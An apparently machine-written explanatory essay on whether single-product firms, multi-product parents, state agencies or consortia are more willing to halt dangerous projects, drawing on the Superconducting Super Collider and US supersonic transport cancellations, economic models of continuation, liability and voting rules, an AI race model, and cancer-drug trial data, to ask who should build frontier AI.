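# Which kinds of institution have stopped large technical projects on safety grounds, and what this implies for who should build frontier AI

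## What counts as stopping a project on safety grounds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of them through training runs, which are long computations that produce or improve a model using thousands of specialised chips. Many researchers think that some future model could do severe harm because people misuse it or lose control of it. If so, a developer may one day have to abandon a training run or withdraw a model, at great cost. Whether it would do so depends on the people in charge and the law, and perhaps also on what kind of organisation it is. The history of other large technical projects offers some evidence on whether the kind of organisation matters.

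One argument holds that a single-purpose company, whose survival depends on one product or line of work, cannot afford to stop when that work turns dangerous. It holds that a multi-product parent (a firm that owns the project as one of several businesses), a government, and a group of governments or other organisations acting together can each afford to stop. The usual reasons concern who can survive the loss. Someone who accepts all four claims will probably want large firms or public bodies to build frontier AI, but the claims are separable, and the argument could be right about start-ups and wrong about governments.

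A single one-product company that stopped would be enough to refute the first part of the claim, taken literally, and some frontier AI developers did pause work in 2026. A claim more worth testing is that single-purpose companies stop less often than other builders with equally good reason to stop.

Even people who want AI development to stop are unsure whether government control would make stopping easier. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from a nonprofit that favours an international halt, consider a US government project to build advanced AI. They think centralising the work might make a later halt simpler, since there would be fewer developers to coordinate. But they also expect such a project to face "military race pressure and business pressure", and they list as an open question how it could have incentives that let it slow down at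 all.

### Builders and outside authorities

Public builders are either state agencies or consortia. A state agency is a government body that itself builds or operates the project, as NASA does with spacecraft. A consortium is a project that several states or organisations own and govern jointly. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the standard example. Real projects can be harder to classify because agencies hire contractors, which may be large firms with plenty of other work. A reasonable rule is to classify a project by the body that directs it and continues to fund it, because that body can decide whether to stop.

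A regulator, court, legislature or electorate that can stop a project it does not run is an outside authority and does not belong on the list of builders. The claim concerns what a builder does when its own work turns dangerous and stopping would mean giving something up. An outside authority usually gives up much less by saying no. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) points out that regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes badly, get little credit when it goes well, and are not held responsible for refusing something good. These incentives do not always produce good decisions (Korzekwa thinks public support for the present nuclear safety regime is badly mistaken). Because a regulator's incentives differ from a builder's, a regulator's decision to shut a company's plant is weak evidence about whether the company would have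 shut it.

The distinction is easiest to miss with governments, because the same state can be on both sides. If a legislature cuts off an agency's money, the government has in one sense stopped its own project, although the agency may have fought to the end to keep it. This seems to be an advantage of public building, since a legislature has to pass a law to stop a private product but can end an agency's project by declining to renew the budget. It is possibly the best argument for the third part of the claim, but it supports only funding that somebody else must renew, and gives no reason to expect restraint from the agency. Anyone designing a public AI project would need to know whether they were relying on the funder or on the agency's own restraint.

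### Five questions

A halt is any decision that stops work already under way, temporarily or permanently. A pause is a halt that is meant to end once stated conditions are met, and a cancellation is a halt with no intended end. A rollback returns a project or product to an earlier or less powerful state, as when a developer withdraws a new model and restores the old one.

1. What stopped? Ending a whole programme is a different act from postponing one launch, and the costs can differ a thousandfold.
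2. Who had the authority to stop it? The answer may be the builder, an outside authority, or a body somewhere between them, such as a safety board inside an agency.
3. Did safety decide the matter? The test is whether the halt would have happened anyway, for lack of money or customers, say.
4. Did the halt come before or after serious harm? Almost any organisation will ground a vehicle that has just killed its crew. Stopping on a warning is harder, and it is the kind of stopping that matters most if the first accident could be very large.
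5. Did work resume, and on what conditions? A pause that ends on a fixed date, whatever the engineers have found by then, is a weak form of safety halt.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the US Department of Energy began building in Ellis County, Texas, with a nonprofit association of research universities as its prime contractor. Its main ring was to be 54 miles around. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after about $2 billion of spending (Riordan 2016, *A bridge too far*).

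The builder was therefore a state agency, and an outside authority stopped the project over its objections. The Senate voted 57 to 42 on 30 September to continue funding, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bulletin *Back from the Precipice* (1993). Less than three weeks later the House voted 282 to 143 to terminate the project, as recorded in AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993), and the House prevailed. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) quotes the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, calling the decision a "devastating blow to basic research". President Clinton signed the bill with regret when the collider was one-fifth complete, according to *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (Deseret News, 1993).

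Congress did not cancel the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 on safety grounds. That summer, Victor Rezendes of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, testified to the House in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993). He said that the Department of Energy's estimate had risen from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, and that even the second figure left out known costs. The department was seeking $1.7 billion from foreign governments but had received only about $15 million by December 1992. A few days after the cancellation, the American Institute of Physics listed its causes in *Looking Back* (1993) as cost, the budget deficit, the missing foreign money, poor bookkeeping and several kinds of politics. The list did not include any danger. Representative Sherwood Boehlert, a leader of the campaign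 against the collider, told the House that the science was good but the country could not afford it.

The fourth question hardly applies, since nobody was worried about harm. On the fifth, Congress set no conditions for a restart. The bill allowed the department $640 million "to be used only to orderly terminate" the project (AIP, *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC*, 1993) and asked for a plan to salvage what it could.

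Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after $2 billion had gone into it, but not on safety grounds, and the agency running the project did not make the decision. The case therefore does not support the third part of the claim. It supports the narrower point that a legislature that votes on a project's funding every year can end it even after spending that much. Riordan points out that CERN's rival collider was never subject to such votes.

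### The US supersonic transport

The American supersonic transport (SST), a planned airliner meant to rival the Anglo-French Concorde, is a harder case. President Kennedy announced the programme in June 1963, the Federal Aviation Administration ran the design competition, and Boeing won it in 1966. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) describes the SST as the first civilian aviation project that the US government sponsored and directed. By the rule above, the builder was again a state agency, even though Boeing, a firm with many other aircraft to sell, would have made the planes.

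A supersonic aircraft trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. *Advice and Dissent*, a book that covers the programme's history, reports that officials already recognised the boom and the engine noise as problems when Kennedy approved the project. Later in the decade, critics added that exhaust in the stratosphere might alter the climate or thin the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The executive branch still continued the project through three presidencies. Bell notes that Nixon chose to continue in 1969 despite growing opposition and conflicting advice.

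Congress stopped the American supersonic transport (SST) programme in 1971, and work never resumed. The House voted 217 to 203 on 18 March to delete the funds, under a new procedure that made each member's vote on an amendment public. The Senate agreed on 24 March by 51 to 46. In May the House tried to use the money meant for closing the programme to continue it instead, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37, a wider margin than before, as The Press reported in *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). The programme had spent nearly a billion dollars by then, but no American SST had flown, so the halt came before the aircraft caused any harm.

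Whether safety decided the matter is less clear. In 1974 Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress, particularly those who had changed sides. Members who had always opposed the aircraft mostly cited the environment, often along with cost. Those who switched from support to opposition mostly said that it cost too much or that other kinds of transport should come first, and many of them still liked the idea of the plane. Bell concludes that neither the economic nor the environmental case would have been enough alone. The method has weaknesses, which Bell partly concedes. The answers came three years or more after the votes, many members did not reply, and politicians have reasons to make their motives look better than they were. Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle*, which draws on archives and interviews with activists, gives the sonic boom the central role instead.

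If Bell is right, the SST would probably have survived without the environmental campaign, but the campaign alone was not enough to stop it, so the third question has no simple yes-or-no answer. The environmental objections were also only partly about safety, since they included skin cancer from a thinner ozone layer but also rattled windows, which are closer to a nuisance. The SST is best classed as a mixed case, in which an outside authority acted before the harm, partly on safety grounds, against the builder's wishes.

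Former senator Eugene McCarthy gave Bell a rule of thumb for such projects. A well-funded project is nearly safe from cancellation if there is one good reason against it, opponents have a fair chance if there are two, and the project is in trouble if there are three. If this holds generally, projects will rarely be stopped for safety alone, and most of the useful evidence will come from cases like the SST, where safety was one of several objections. As the SST's cost grew, some members of Congress moved towards supporting it because they didn't want to waste the money already spent. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. The economist Paul Samuelson told the Senate that if $800 million wasted was a good reason to continue, $1,800 million would soon be a better one.

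### Why counting is hard

Comparing the total number of halts under each kind of builder would be misleading for several reasons.

Some halts are much easier to find than others. The halt of the SST left roll calls, hearings and a thesis. A firm that drops a dangerous product at an internal meeting may leave no record that an outsider can find, and projects that nobody began are even harder to find. For this reason, Matthijs Maas (2022) calls *Paths Untaken*, a survey of technologies that people held back, a "low estimate". Maas adds that people remember failures of arms control better than machines that were never built.

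The gaps in the record probably differ between kinds of builder, which would distort comparisons more than an even shortage of records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agencies and single-purpose companies each ran 100 projects that ought to have stopped, and that each stopped 50. If nine in ten of the agencies' halts become public but only three in ten of the companies' do, a historian will find 45 agency halts and 15 company halts, and conclude that agencies are three times as willing to stop. Secret military programmes could cause the opposite error.

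The claim is about a rate, H/D, where D is the number of projects by a given form of builder that should have stopped, judged on what people knew at the time, and H is the number of those that did. Nobody keeps a list of the projects in D. Those that went ahead and killed people are easy to find because inquiries follow, but projects that took the same risk without an accident mostly go unrecorded, so a builder with many of them will look more careful than it was. A full comparison would also need to measure how often each form of builder halts safe work, since a builder that stopped every project would have a perfect rate.

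Maas also finds it hard to separate the motives for restraint after the fact, and thinks that real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure lay behind it only in "a few cases". Some of the survey's interpretations are disputable. For example, it attributes the decline of the early electric car to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries seem at least as likely a cause.

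These cases are still useful, but a list of famous halts can't show how often institutions stop projects on safety grounds. Estimating that rate requires searching as carefully for launches and programmes that went ahead as for those that were halted.

### Earlier surveys of technological restraint

Maas' survey is the broader of two earlier efforts. Its cases include a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas' longlist held about 160 candidate cases, many not yet properly analysed. The survey arranges its cases by technology and by the reason for restraint. Its closest remark on who should build a technology is that strong ownership by a single institution seems to have helped past restraint, and that AI mostly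 lacks this. But that remark concerns how many institutions controlled a technology, not what kind they were, since a single owner could be a ministry or a monopoly.

The other effort is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. The project looks for cases where an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. This definition leaves out a company that stops because an accident would ruin it, which is one of the more common reasons a company might have for stopping.

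By October 2023 the project had investigated three cases: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, described the rest only as plausible. In each of the three, much of the resistance came from outside the would-be builder. Climate scientists and campaigners resisted geoengineering, voters and regulators resisted nuclear power, and the ethics boards that review medical research resisted the vaccine trials. Korzekwa's main doubt about the cases is whether anyone was really tempted, since the benefits, though enormous, would have gone largely to the public. The list's column for key actors puts the firms that would have run the vaccine trials in the same cell as the boards that could forbid them ("Pharmaceutical Companies, IRBs").

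## Why the form of an organisation might affect its willingness to stop

Economists who study investment attribute one-product companies' reluctance to stop more to managers than to money, the usual explanation, because managers may lose their positions even when stopping would leave the shareholders better off. Stein (1997) gave an influential version of this argument in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*. He argued that a parent firm's headquarters can allocate money well among its own projects, through what is called an internal capital market, because, unlike a bank, it has the authority to take money from one project and give it to a better one. A company with a single project has no better one to fund, so its managers must either carry on or hand the money back.

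### The continuation inequality

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, turned this argument into a simple model of drug development. A company has finished a small first trial, mainly of safety, and must decide whether to pay for a larger one that also tests whether the drug works. Managers who cared only about the company's value would continue when

pX − I ≥ A

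Here p is the probability that the larger trial succeeds, X is the expected payoff from developing the drug further if it does (a failed trial pays nothing), I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. Managers who also gain something personally from the project's survival, worth b to them, continue when

pX − I + b ≥ A

If p = 0.2, X = 100, I = 25 and A = 0, the trial is worth 0.2 × 100 − 25 = −5 to the company, so the company should stop. But if b = 8, the trial is worth −5 + 8 = 3 to the managers, so they continue. Neither inequality includes money already spent, so escalation of commitment, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory, would be a reason to continue in addition to b.

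Guedj and Scharfstein suggest three things that b might stand for. The managers may have skills that are useful only on this project, or only in this firm, and that lose their value if it closes. Or b may measure over-optimism, in which case the managers sincerely believe they are serving the shareholders. A generous payment for closing a project might compensate managers for skills that lose their value, but it would do little to sway a founder who is sure the drug will work.

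A shortage of money makes the company in this model more likely to stop. Suppose it has cash C and must raise the rest of the trial's cost from investors. They will put up I − C only if they expect to get back more than that, which requires pX − I > −C. In the example, the company needs more than 5 in cash, so a company with 10 runs the bad trial and one with 3 can't, however much its managers want to. This is nearly the reverse of the popular argument, in which a start-up carries on because it is short of money. The single-purpose company to worry about is one that has just raised a great deal of money. The cancer-drug trials that Guedj and Scharfstein studied show the same pattern.

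### When a parent firm stops more easily

Project leaders in a large firm also gain from keeping their projects alive, but more senior managers decide which projects to fund. Those managers may like having many projects, but they usually have no reason to prefer a particular one. Suppose a firm has four projects that cost 25 each and are worth 12, 4, 1 and −5 to it after costs. If its senior managers gain 8 from any project they keep, they value the four at 20, 12, 9 and 3. With only 75 to spend, they fund the first three and drop the one that loses money. The gain of 8 doesn't affect their choice because it is the same for every project.

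The result depends on money being scarce. With 100 to spend, the same managers would fund all four, because even the worst project gives them a total of +3. Guedj and Scharfstein state this condition in passing (the managers "cannot choose to undertake all of the projects"), but it matters here because a parent rich enough to fund everything it likes behaves much like a start-up with plenty of cash.

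The argument also depends on b, the value that the people who decide place on keeping a project, being the same for every project. Suppose the losing project is the firm's flagship, or the chief executive's own idea, and keeping it is worth 20 to them. Its total rises to 15, putting it second, so the firm drops the project worth 1 instead. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) acknowledges such "pet" projects as an exception to Stein's earlier argument. For many large technology companies, frontier AI is probably closer to a flagship than to one drug among forty.

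Scharfstein and Stein focused on a different failure, in which strong divisions end up subsidising weak ones. In their model, a division's manager can spend time running the division or improving their chances of a job elsewhere. The manager of a weak division gives up less output by job-hunting, so does more of it, and the chief executive must offer something extra to keep them. The chief executive personally gives up less by offering a larger investment budget than by offering cash, although the shareholders would prefer cash. The weak division therefore gets money it should not have. If this is common, a parent company with other businesses may still keep funding the division it most needs to cut off. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* similarly notes that top managers may be constrained in practice, even though they have the right to move money as they like. Stein's own model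 implies that headquarters sometimes does better with a small and focused set of projects, which counts against the view that a more diversified parent is always safer.

### Liability and firms too poor to pay

The bad projects discussed so far lose money for their owners. A dangerous project can be very profitable, and then neither investors nor headquarters have a financial reason to stop it unless they expect to pay for the harm. Liability law is supposed to make them pay, but a firm can't pay more than it has.

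In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a firm with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm exactly like one that causes $30,000, since it loses everything either way. The paper's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

The same reasoning applies to a decision to stop. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to a firm and carries a 1% chance of harm costing 5,000. The expected harm is 50, so the firm ought to stop. But if its assets are only 200, it expects to pay 1% of 200, or 2, and it continues. A firm with assets of 3,000 expects to pay 30 and stops. In this example, a firm stops only if its assets exceed 1,000. The decision depends on how much the firm has to lose, not on how many products it sells, and a rich one-product company has more to lose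 than a struggling conglomerate.

These numbers are for strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that this rule gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful firm owes nothing, so even a firm whose assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm will take full care. But such a firm also has less reason to ask whether it should do the work at all. Negligence law is therefore better at making firms careful than at stopping projects that are dangerous even when done carefully.

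A large parent company can also deliberately shield its assets by putting the risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, since victims can normally claim only against the subsidiary. One possible remedy Shavell lists is "piercing the corporate veil", which means making the shareholder (here the parent) pay. He expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the parent has assets at stake and can control the subsidiary.

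Lawmakers can require insurance, which makes the firm pay for the expected harm through its premium, but a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care if the insurer can't see how careful it is. They can instead require a minimum level of assets, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that this may keep out poorer firms that ought to be allowed in. Neither remedy does much about harm so large that no firm or insurer could pay for it, and for harm of that size the parent's advantage over the start-up mostly disappears.

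### Why governments might stop less readily

A government rich enough to survive the loss of a project can also afford to keep funding a bad one. In 1979 and 1980, the economist János Kornai observed that state firms in socialist economies paid little attention to losses because they expected the state to cover them. He used the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation that a funder will cover overruns instead of letting a project fail.

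Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed how this expectation can arise even when the funder wants only profit. In their model, a good project needs one unit of capital and a poor project needs two, but the funder learns which kind it has only after committing the first unit. Suppose a poor project returns 1.5. It costs 2, so it should never have begun. But once the first unit is spent, the funder can get 1.5 back by spending one more, so it continues. Managers can foresee this, so the threat to cut off poor projects does not deter them from starting one.

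Splitting the capital between two funders can solve the problem. The original funder must then persuade a newcomer to pay for the second stage by promising it part of the return. With less to gain, the original funder puts less effort into overseeing the project, and the return falls, say to 0.9. The second stage is then not worth its cost of 1, so managers with poor projects don't ask for money in the first place. A government that tries to maximise the benefit to everyone is more willing than a profit-seeking funder to finish a poor project. If finishing it returns 0.9 and is worth another 0.3 to the people working on it, the government counts a benefit of 1.2 against a cost of 1 and funds it.

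The model deals with cancellation, and it may imply the opposite for a pause. During a pause, someone has to keep paying for staff and equipment while the project brings in no money. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that funders who are quick to cut off poor projects also tend to underfund good ones that are slow to make money, and a safety pause makes any project slower. A state agency may therefore be more willing than a start-up to stop for a year but less willing to stop for good. Soft budgets are perhaps less of a worry for someone who wants a builder that can wait for safety research to catch up than for someone who wants one that can abandon the project.

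Politicians can also have a personal stake in continuing a project. A minister who has promised a national triumph loses face by cancelling it, while taxpayers bear the cost of going on. *White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik, 2017) explains projects that cost society more than they return as an inefficient way of passing money to particular groups, attractive to politicians who find it hard to make credible promises by other means. On this view, proof that a project is a waste may not persuade politicians to cancel it, because they value it as a way of delivering money to those groups.

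*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) argues that governments are also bad at regulating themselves. It assumes that firms and agencies obey a rule when breaking it would hurt them more than obeying it, and argues that agencies find it harder to obey and have less to fear if they don't. An agency has to win political support for the money that compliance requires, whereas a firm can often pass the cost on to customers. A regulator is also less likely to punish an agency, because a fine falls on the same public that the regulator serves and closing the agency is rarely possible. Agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that builds dams and power stations, lost a series of disputes over environmental law at its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

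James Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977, in a passage quoted by Konisky and Teodoro, that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." They thought that people who wanted more regulation might do better to leave day-to-day management in private hands. If Wilson and Rachal were right, a government that takes over a dangerous project may weaken the outside authority that would otherwise have stopped it. This would be less of a problem for an agency that answers to a legislature with no stake in the project, as the votes against the American supersonic transport suggest.

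### Consortia and default rules

A consortium has several decision-makers, so its behaviour depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. If a committee has n members, each approves a project independently with probability q, and the project needs at least k approvals, then the probability that it goes ahead is

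Σ (n choose j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

Suppose a consortium has five members, each independently 80% likely to favour continuing. If any member can veto further work, it continues with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. If a simple majority decides, it continues about 94% of the time. If stopping requires all five to agree, work stops with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. A halt is therefore about 2,000 times as likely when any member can veto as when stopping must be unanimous, even though the members are just as likely to favour continuing in both cases.

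The fact that a project is international is therefore weak evidence of whether it will stop. One needs to know whether its members must vote for each new stage or have already committed to pay until the end. A hold point is a stage that work may not pass until a named authority approves, so stopping is the default.

Making it easier to stop projects also means blocking more sound ones, because members sometimes misjudge them. If each member were 95% likely to approve a sound project, the veto rule would block it about 23% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best rule depends on what share of projects are bad and how much harm those do compared with the good that sound ones do. A demanding rule is easier to justify when a bad project could be catastrophic.

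The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Members of a real consortium read the same technical reports, often written by the project's own staff, and talk to each other before voting. Some have domestic firms with contracts on the project, and a member that wants to stop may keep quiet to avoid blame for wrecking it. Suppose that all five adopt a common view half the time, with an 80% chance that it favours continuing, and judge independently the rest of the time. Under the veto rule, work now continues about 56% of the time instead of 33%. Under the rule that requires unanimity to stop, it stops about 10% of the time instead of 0.03%. The choice of rule still matters a great deal, but less than it would if members judged independently, and it would make no difference if they always agreed.

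### Competition between builders

Sah and Stiglitz also describe a polyarchy, in which a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it. Five separate developers that can each build the same dangerous system alone are in a similar position, because the technology can go ahead even if most of them would stop. With the numbers above, at least one of them continues 99.97% of the time. Competition also affects how willing each developer is to stop.

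*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this effect. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

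Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives an equilibrium safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. Below full safety, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

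With μ = 1 and e = 1, five teams produce a disaster 80% of the time and two teams 50% of the time. If the two teams also halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. Telling teams how capable they are raises the risk. With two teams, it rises from 50% to 67% when each also knows the other's capability. Merging teams usually lowers the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams know only their own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, having more teams can be safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

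The model shows that a builder with no private attachment to a project may still cut back on safety if it fears losing the race. But it doesn't distinguish a start-up from a ministry, so it can't show that organisational form is unimportant.

Rivalry can affect the continuation inequality through A, the value to the builder of stopping. In the earlier example A was 0, and a builder with b = 0 stopped because the project was worth −5. If stopping would let a rival take 10 from the builder's other business, A becomes −10, and the builder continues because losing 5 on the project is better than losing 10. A multi-product parent may face more of this pressure than a start-up because it has other businesses that a rival could take from. Governments can face the same pressure if they think a rival state will gain a military advantage.

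In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories accepted that no single company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They included staff of Google and Meta, which have very large businesses besides AI, and of OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend mainly on AI models. This is some evidence that employees at both kinds of company feel the pressure. It is weaker evidence that companies cannot resist it, since Axios also reports that OpenAI had paused its own model training after a security breach.

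### What each theory predicts

The table compares the predictions for each form of builder, other things being equal. Most entries for consortia are inferences, because only the theory of decision rules deals with consortia directly.

| Theory | Single-purpose company | Multi-product parent | State agency | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefits of continuing | Continues too often, especially when it has plenty of cash | Stops more readily if money is scarce and the project is not a favourite | Continues if officials' careers or prestige depend on the project | Depends on what each member's officials stand to lose |
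| Liability | Continues if the possible harm far exceeds its assets | Stops more readily, unless a subsidiary shields it or the harm exceeds its assets too | Little effect, since the public pays | Little effect, for the same reason |
| Soft budget constraint | Easier to cancel if it has many funders, but less able to afford a long pause | Continues if headquarters can always find more money | Seldom cancels, but can afford to pause | Harder to refinance if every member must agree to pay more |
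| Self-regulation | An outside authority can fine or close it | An outside authority can fine or close it | Outside authorities are weaker | Outside authorities are probably weak |
| Decision rule | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Often stops if any member can veto continuing, almost never if stopping needs unanimity |
| Racing | Cuts safety as rivals and enmity increase | The same, with other businesses also at risk | The same, if it fears a rival state | Safer if it absorbs rivals, but not if it faces another bloc |

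## Statistical comparisons of firms and public bodies

Drug development offers the best statistics on who stops projects, because every company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must take it through the same stages, and outsiders can see which drugs move on. Other researchers have compared public and private owners of power stations and waterworks, nuclear plants before and after a sale, and the time carmakers take to recall defective cars. None of this work directly measures how often each kind of builder stops dangerous projects, but researchers can use it to test some of the theories, especially the one about managers who gain personally from continuing a project.

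### Cancer drugs at young and established companies

Phase I, the small first trial in Guedj and Scharfstein's model, typically involves fewer than 30 people. Phase II, the larger trial that follows, involves up to a few hundred, and Phase III can involve thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein cite average costs at large companies of about $15 million for Phase I, $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III.

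The study tested its model on 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. It grouped the companies by revenue. "Early stage" companies had revenues of at most $30 million a year and usually only one or two drugs in trials. "Mature" companies had median revenues of about $13.5 billion. Revenue is a rough stand-in for the number of products, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

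The early-stage companies moved 61.4% of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3% for the mature companies, but the early-stage companies' drugs then did worse. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their Phase II patients, compared with 12% for the mature companies. Within three more years, the early-stage companies had moved 13.6% of these drugs into Phase III, while the mature companies had moved 34.9%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually approved 8.5% of the drugs that early-stage companies had moved quickly into Phase II and 28.6% of those from mature companies.

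Most of the difference came from early-stage companies with plenty of cash. The last column of this table is calculated from the counts in the others.

| Company | Drugs in Phase I | Moved to Phase II within two years | Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | Share of Phase I drugs that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) | 15.8% |
| Early stage, less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 12.7% |
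| Early stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) | 2.4% |

The poorer early-stage companies behaved much like the mature ones, as the continuation inequality predicts for companies that must persuade investors to fund the next trial. Having a single product seems to have mattered mainly when a company didn't need outside money. The numbers are small, though. The cash-rich companies had one success among 31 drugs, so a second would have doubled their success rate.

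Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that small companies took more long shots because their drugs would earn more if they worked. The gap in how often drugs moved to Phase II stayed at about 16 percentage points after they adjusted for market size, the drug's novelty and the Phase I results. The early-stage companies' successful drugs also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in the first year against $99.7 million for the other companies' drugs, although only seven of the early-stage companies' drugs reached the market. More than 60% of the early-stage companies' drugs had some kind of alliance, usually with a large drug company, but these moved to Phase II about as often as the rest.

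The last column of the table is hard to explain by managers' motives alone. If all the companies had started with equally promising drugs and judged them equally well, a company that was reluctant to stop would have carried forward every drug that a stricter company did, plus some worse ones. It would have wasted money, but it should have had at least as many successes per drug started. The cash-rich companies had far fewer, so they probably also had worse drugs to begin with or were worse at developing them. Reluctance to stop could explain why they ran so many Phase II trials, but it can't by itself explain why almost none of those trials led to a success.

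The two-year limit is another weakness because it counts slow drugs as stopped. About three in ten of the drugs that eventually reached Phase II took longer than two years, and a large bureaucracy may take longer to start a trial. Guedj and Scharfstein also ran an analysis without the limit and found that early-stage companies had a 58% higher chance of moving to Phase II at any given time, but a difference in speed would produce that result too. Nobody can tell how many good drugs the mature companies dropped, because a drug that never enters Phase II is never tested to see whether it works.

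The study's main limitation for the question of safety is that the bad decisions were mostly decisions to keep testing drugs that did not shrink tumours. That wastes money and may deprive patients of the chance of a better treatment, but it is different from continuing with something known to be dangerous. Phase I does test for danger, and the share of patients who had a toxic reaction did not significantly predict whether a company went on to Phase II, though with 235 drugs the study could easily have missed a real effect. The study therefore supports the claim that rich one-product companies are slow to abandon failing work, but it does not show whether they are also slow to abandon work that is succeeding but hazardous. That is arguably a harder test, because success gives investors a reason to want to continue as well.

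### Experience and selection

Large drug companies may do better in late trials because they have run more of them. Patricia Danzon, Sean Nicholson and Nuno Pereira studied projects from more than 900 firms between 1988 and 2000. They found that small firms' drugs were slightly more likely than large firms' to move from Phase I to Phase II, but less likely to move from Phase II to Phase III. The cancer drugs showed the same pattern, with a larger difference at the first step. The researchers attributed the pattern to learning by doing, since companies with more overall experience had much better results in the larger and more complicated trials. Guedj and Scharfstein reply that small companies may do poorly in Phase II because they bring poor drugs into it. The difficulty with the last column of the table suggests that both explanations may be partly right.

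Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009), in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, tried to separate how good a company's drugs are from how choosy it is about testing them. Their data cover more than 3,000 projects that began laboratory and animal tests between 1980 and 1994, with outcomes up to 2005. Their model resembles the continuation inequality without the managers' private benefits. A company takes a drug into human trials if its chance of success is above D/V, where D is the cost of the trials and V is the extra revenue from success. If the trials cost 20 and success would bring in 100, the threshold is 20%. For a company without a sales force, success might bring in only 50, which raises the threshold to 40%. That company will have a higher success rate in trials even if its scientists are no better, so success rates alone are weak evidence of either skill or willingness to stop.

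After allowing for this, they found established companies were still better than new biotechnology companies at developing drugs. Older biotechnology companies resembled the established ones in their results and in how they chose drugs. This is some evidence against the idea that the type of company matters in itself, because biotechnology companies seem to outgrow the problem. But older companies usually have more products as well as more experience, and the model treats all human trials as one stage, so it can't be used to tell which companies stop after Phase I. The model also assumes that commercial motives affect only the decision to begin human trials. If managers are reluctant to drop drugs later on, as Guedj and Scharfstein believe, some of that reluctance will appear in the model as lack of skill.

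### Large companies that carry on too long

A firm with many products loses its advantage if the people who decide have a personal stake in one project. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) describes how drug companies have created such stakes by paying managers partly for moving drugs into the next phase. The share of companies in its sample that tied pay to research goals of this kind rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020.

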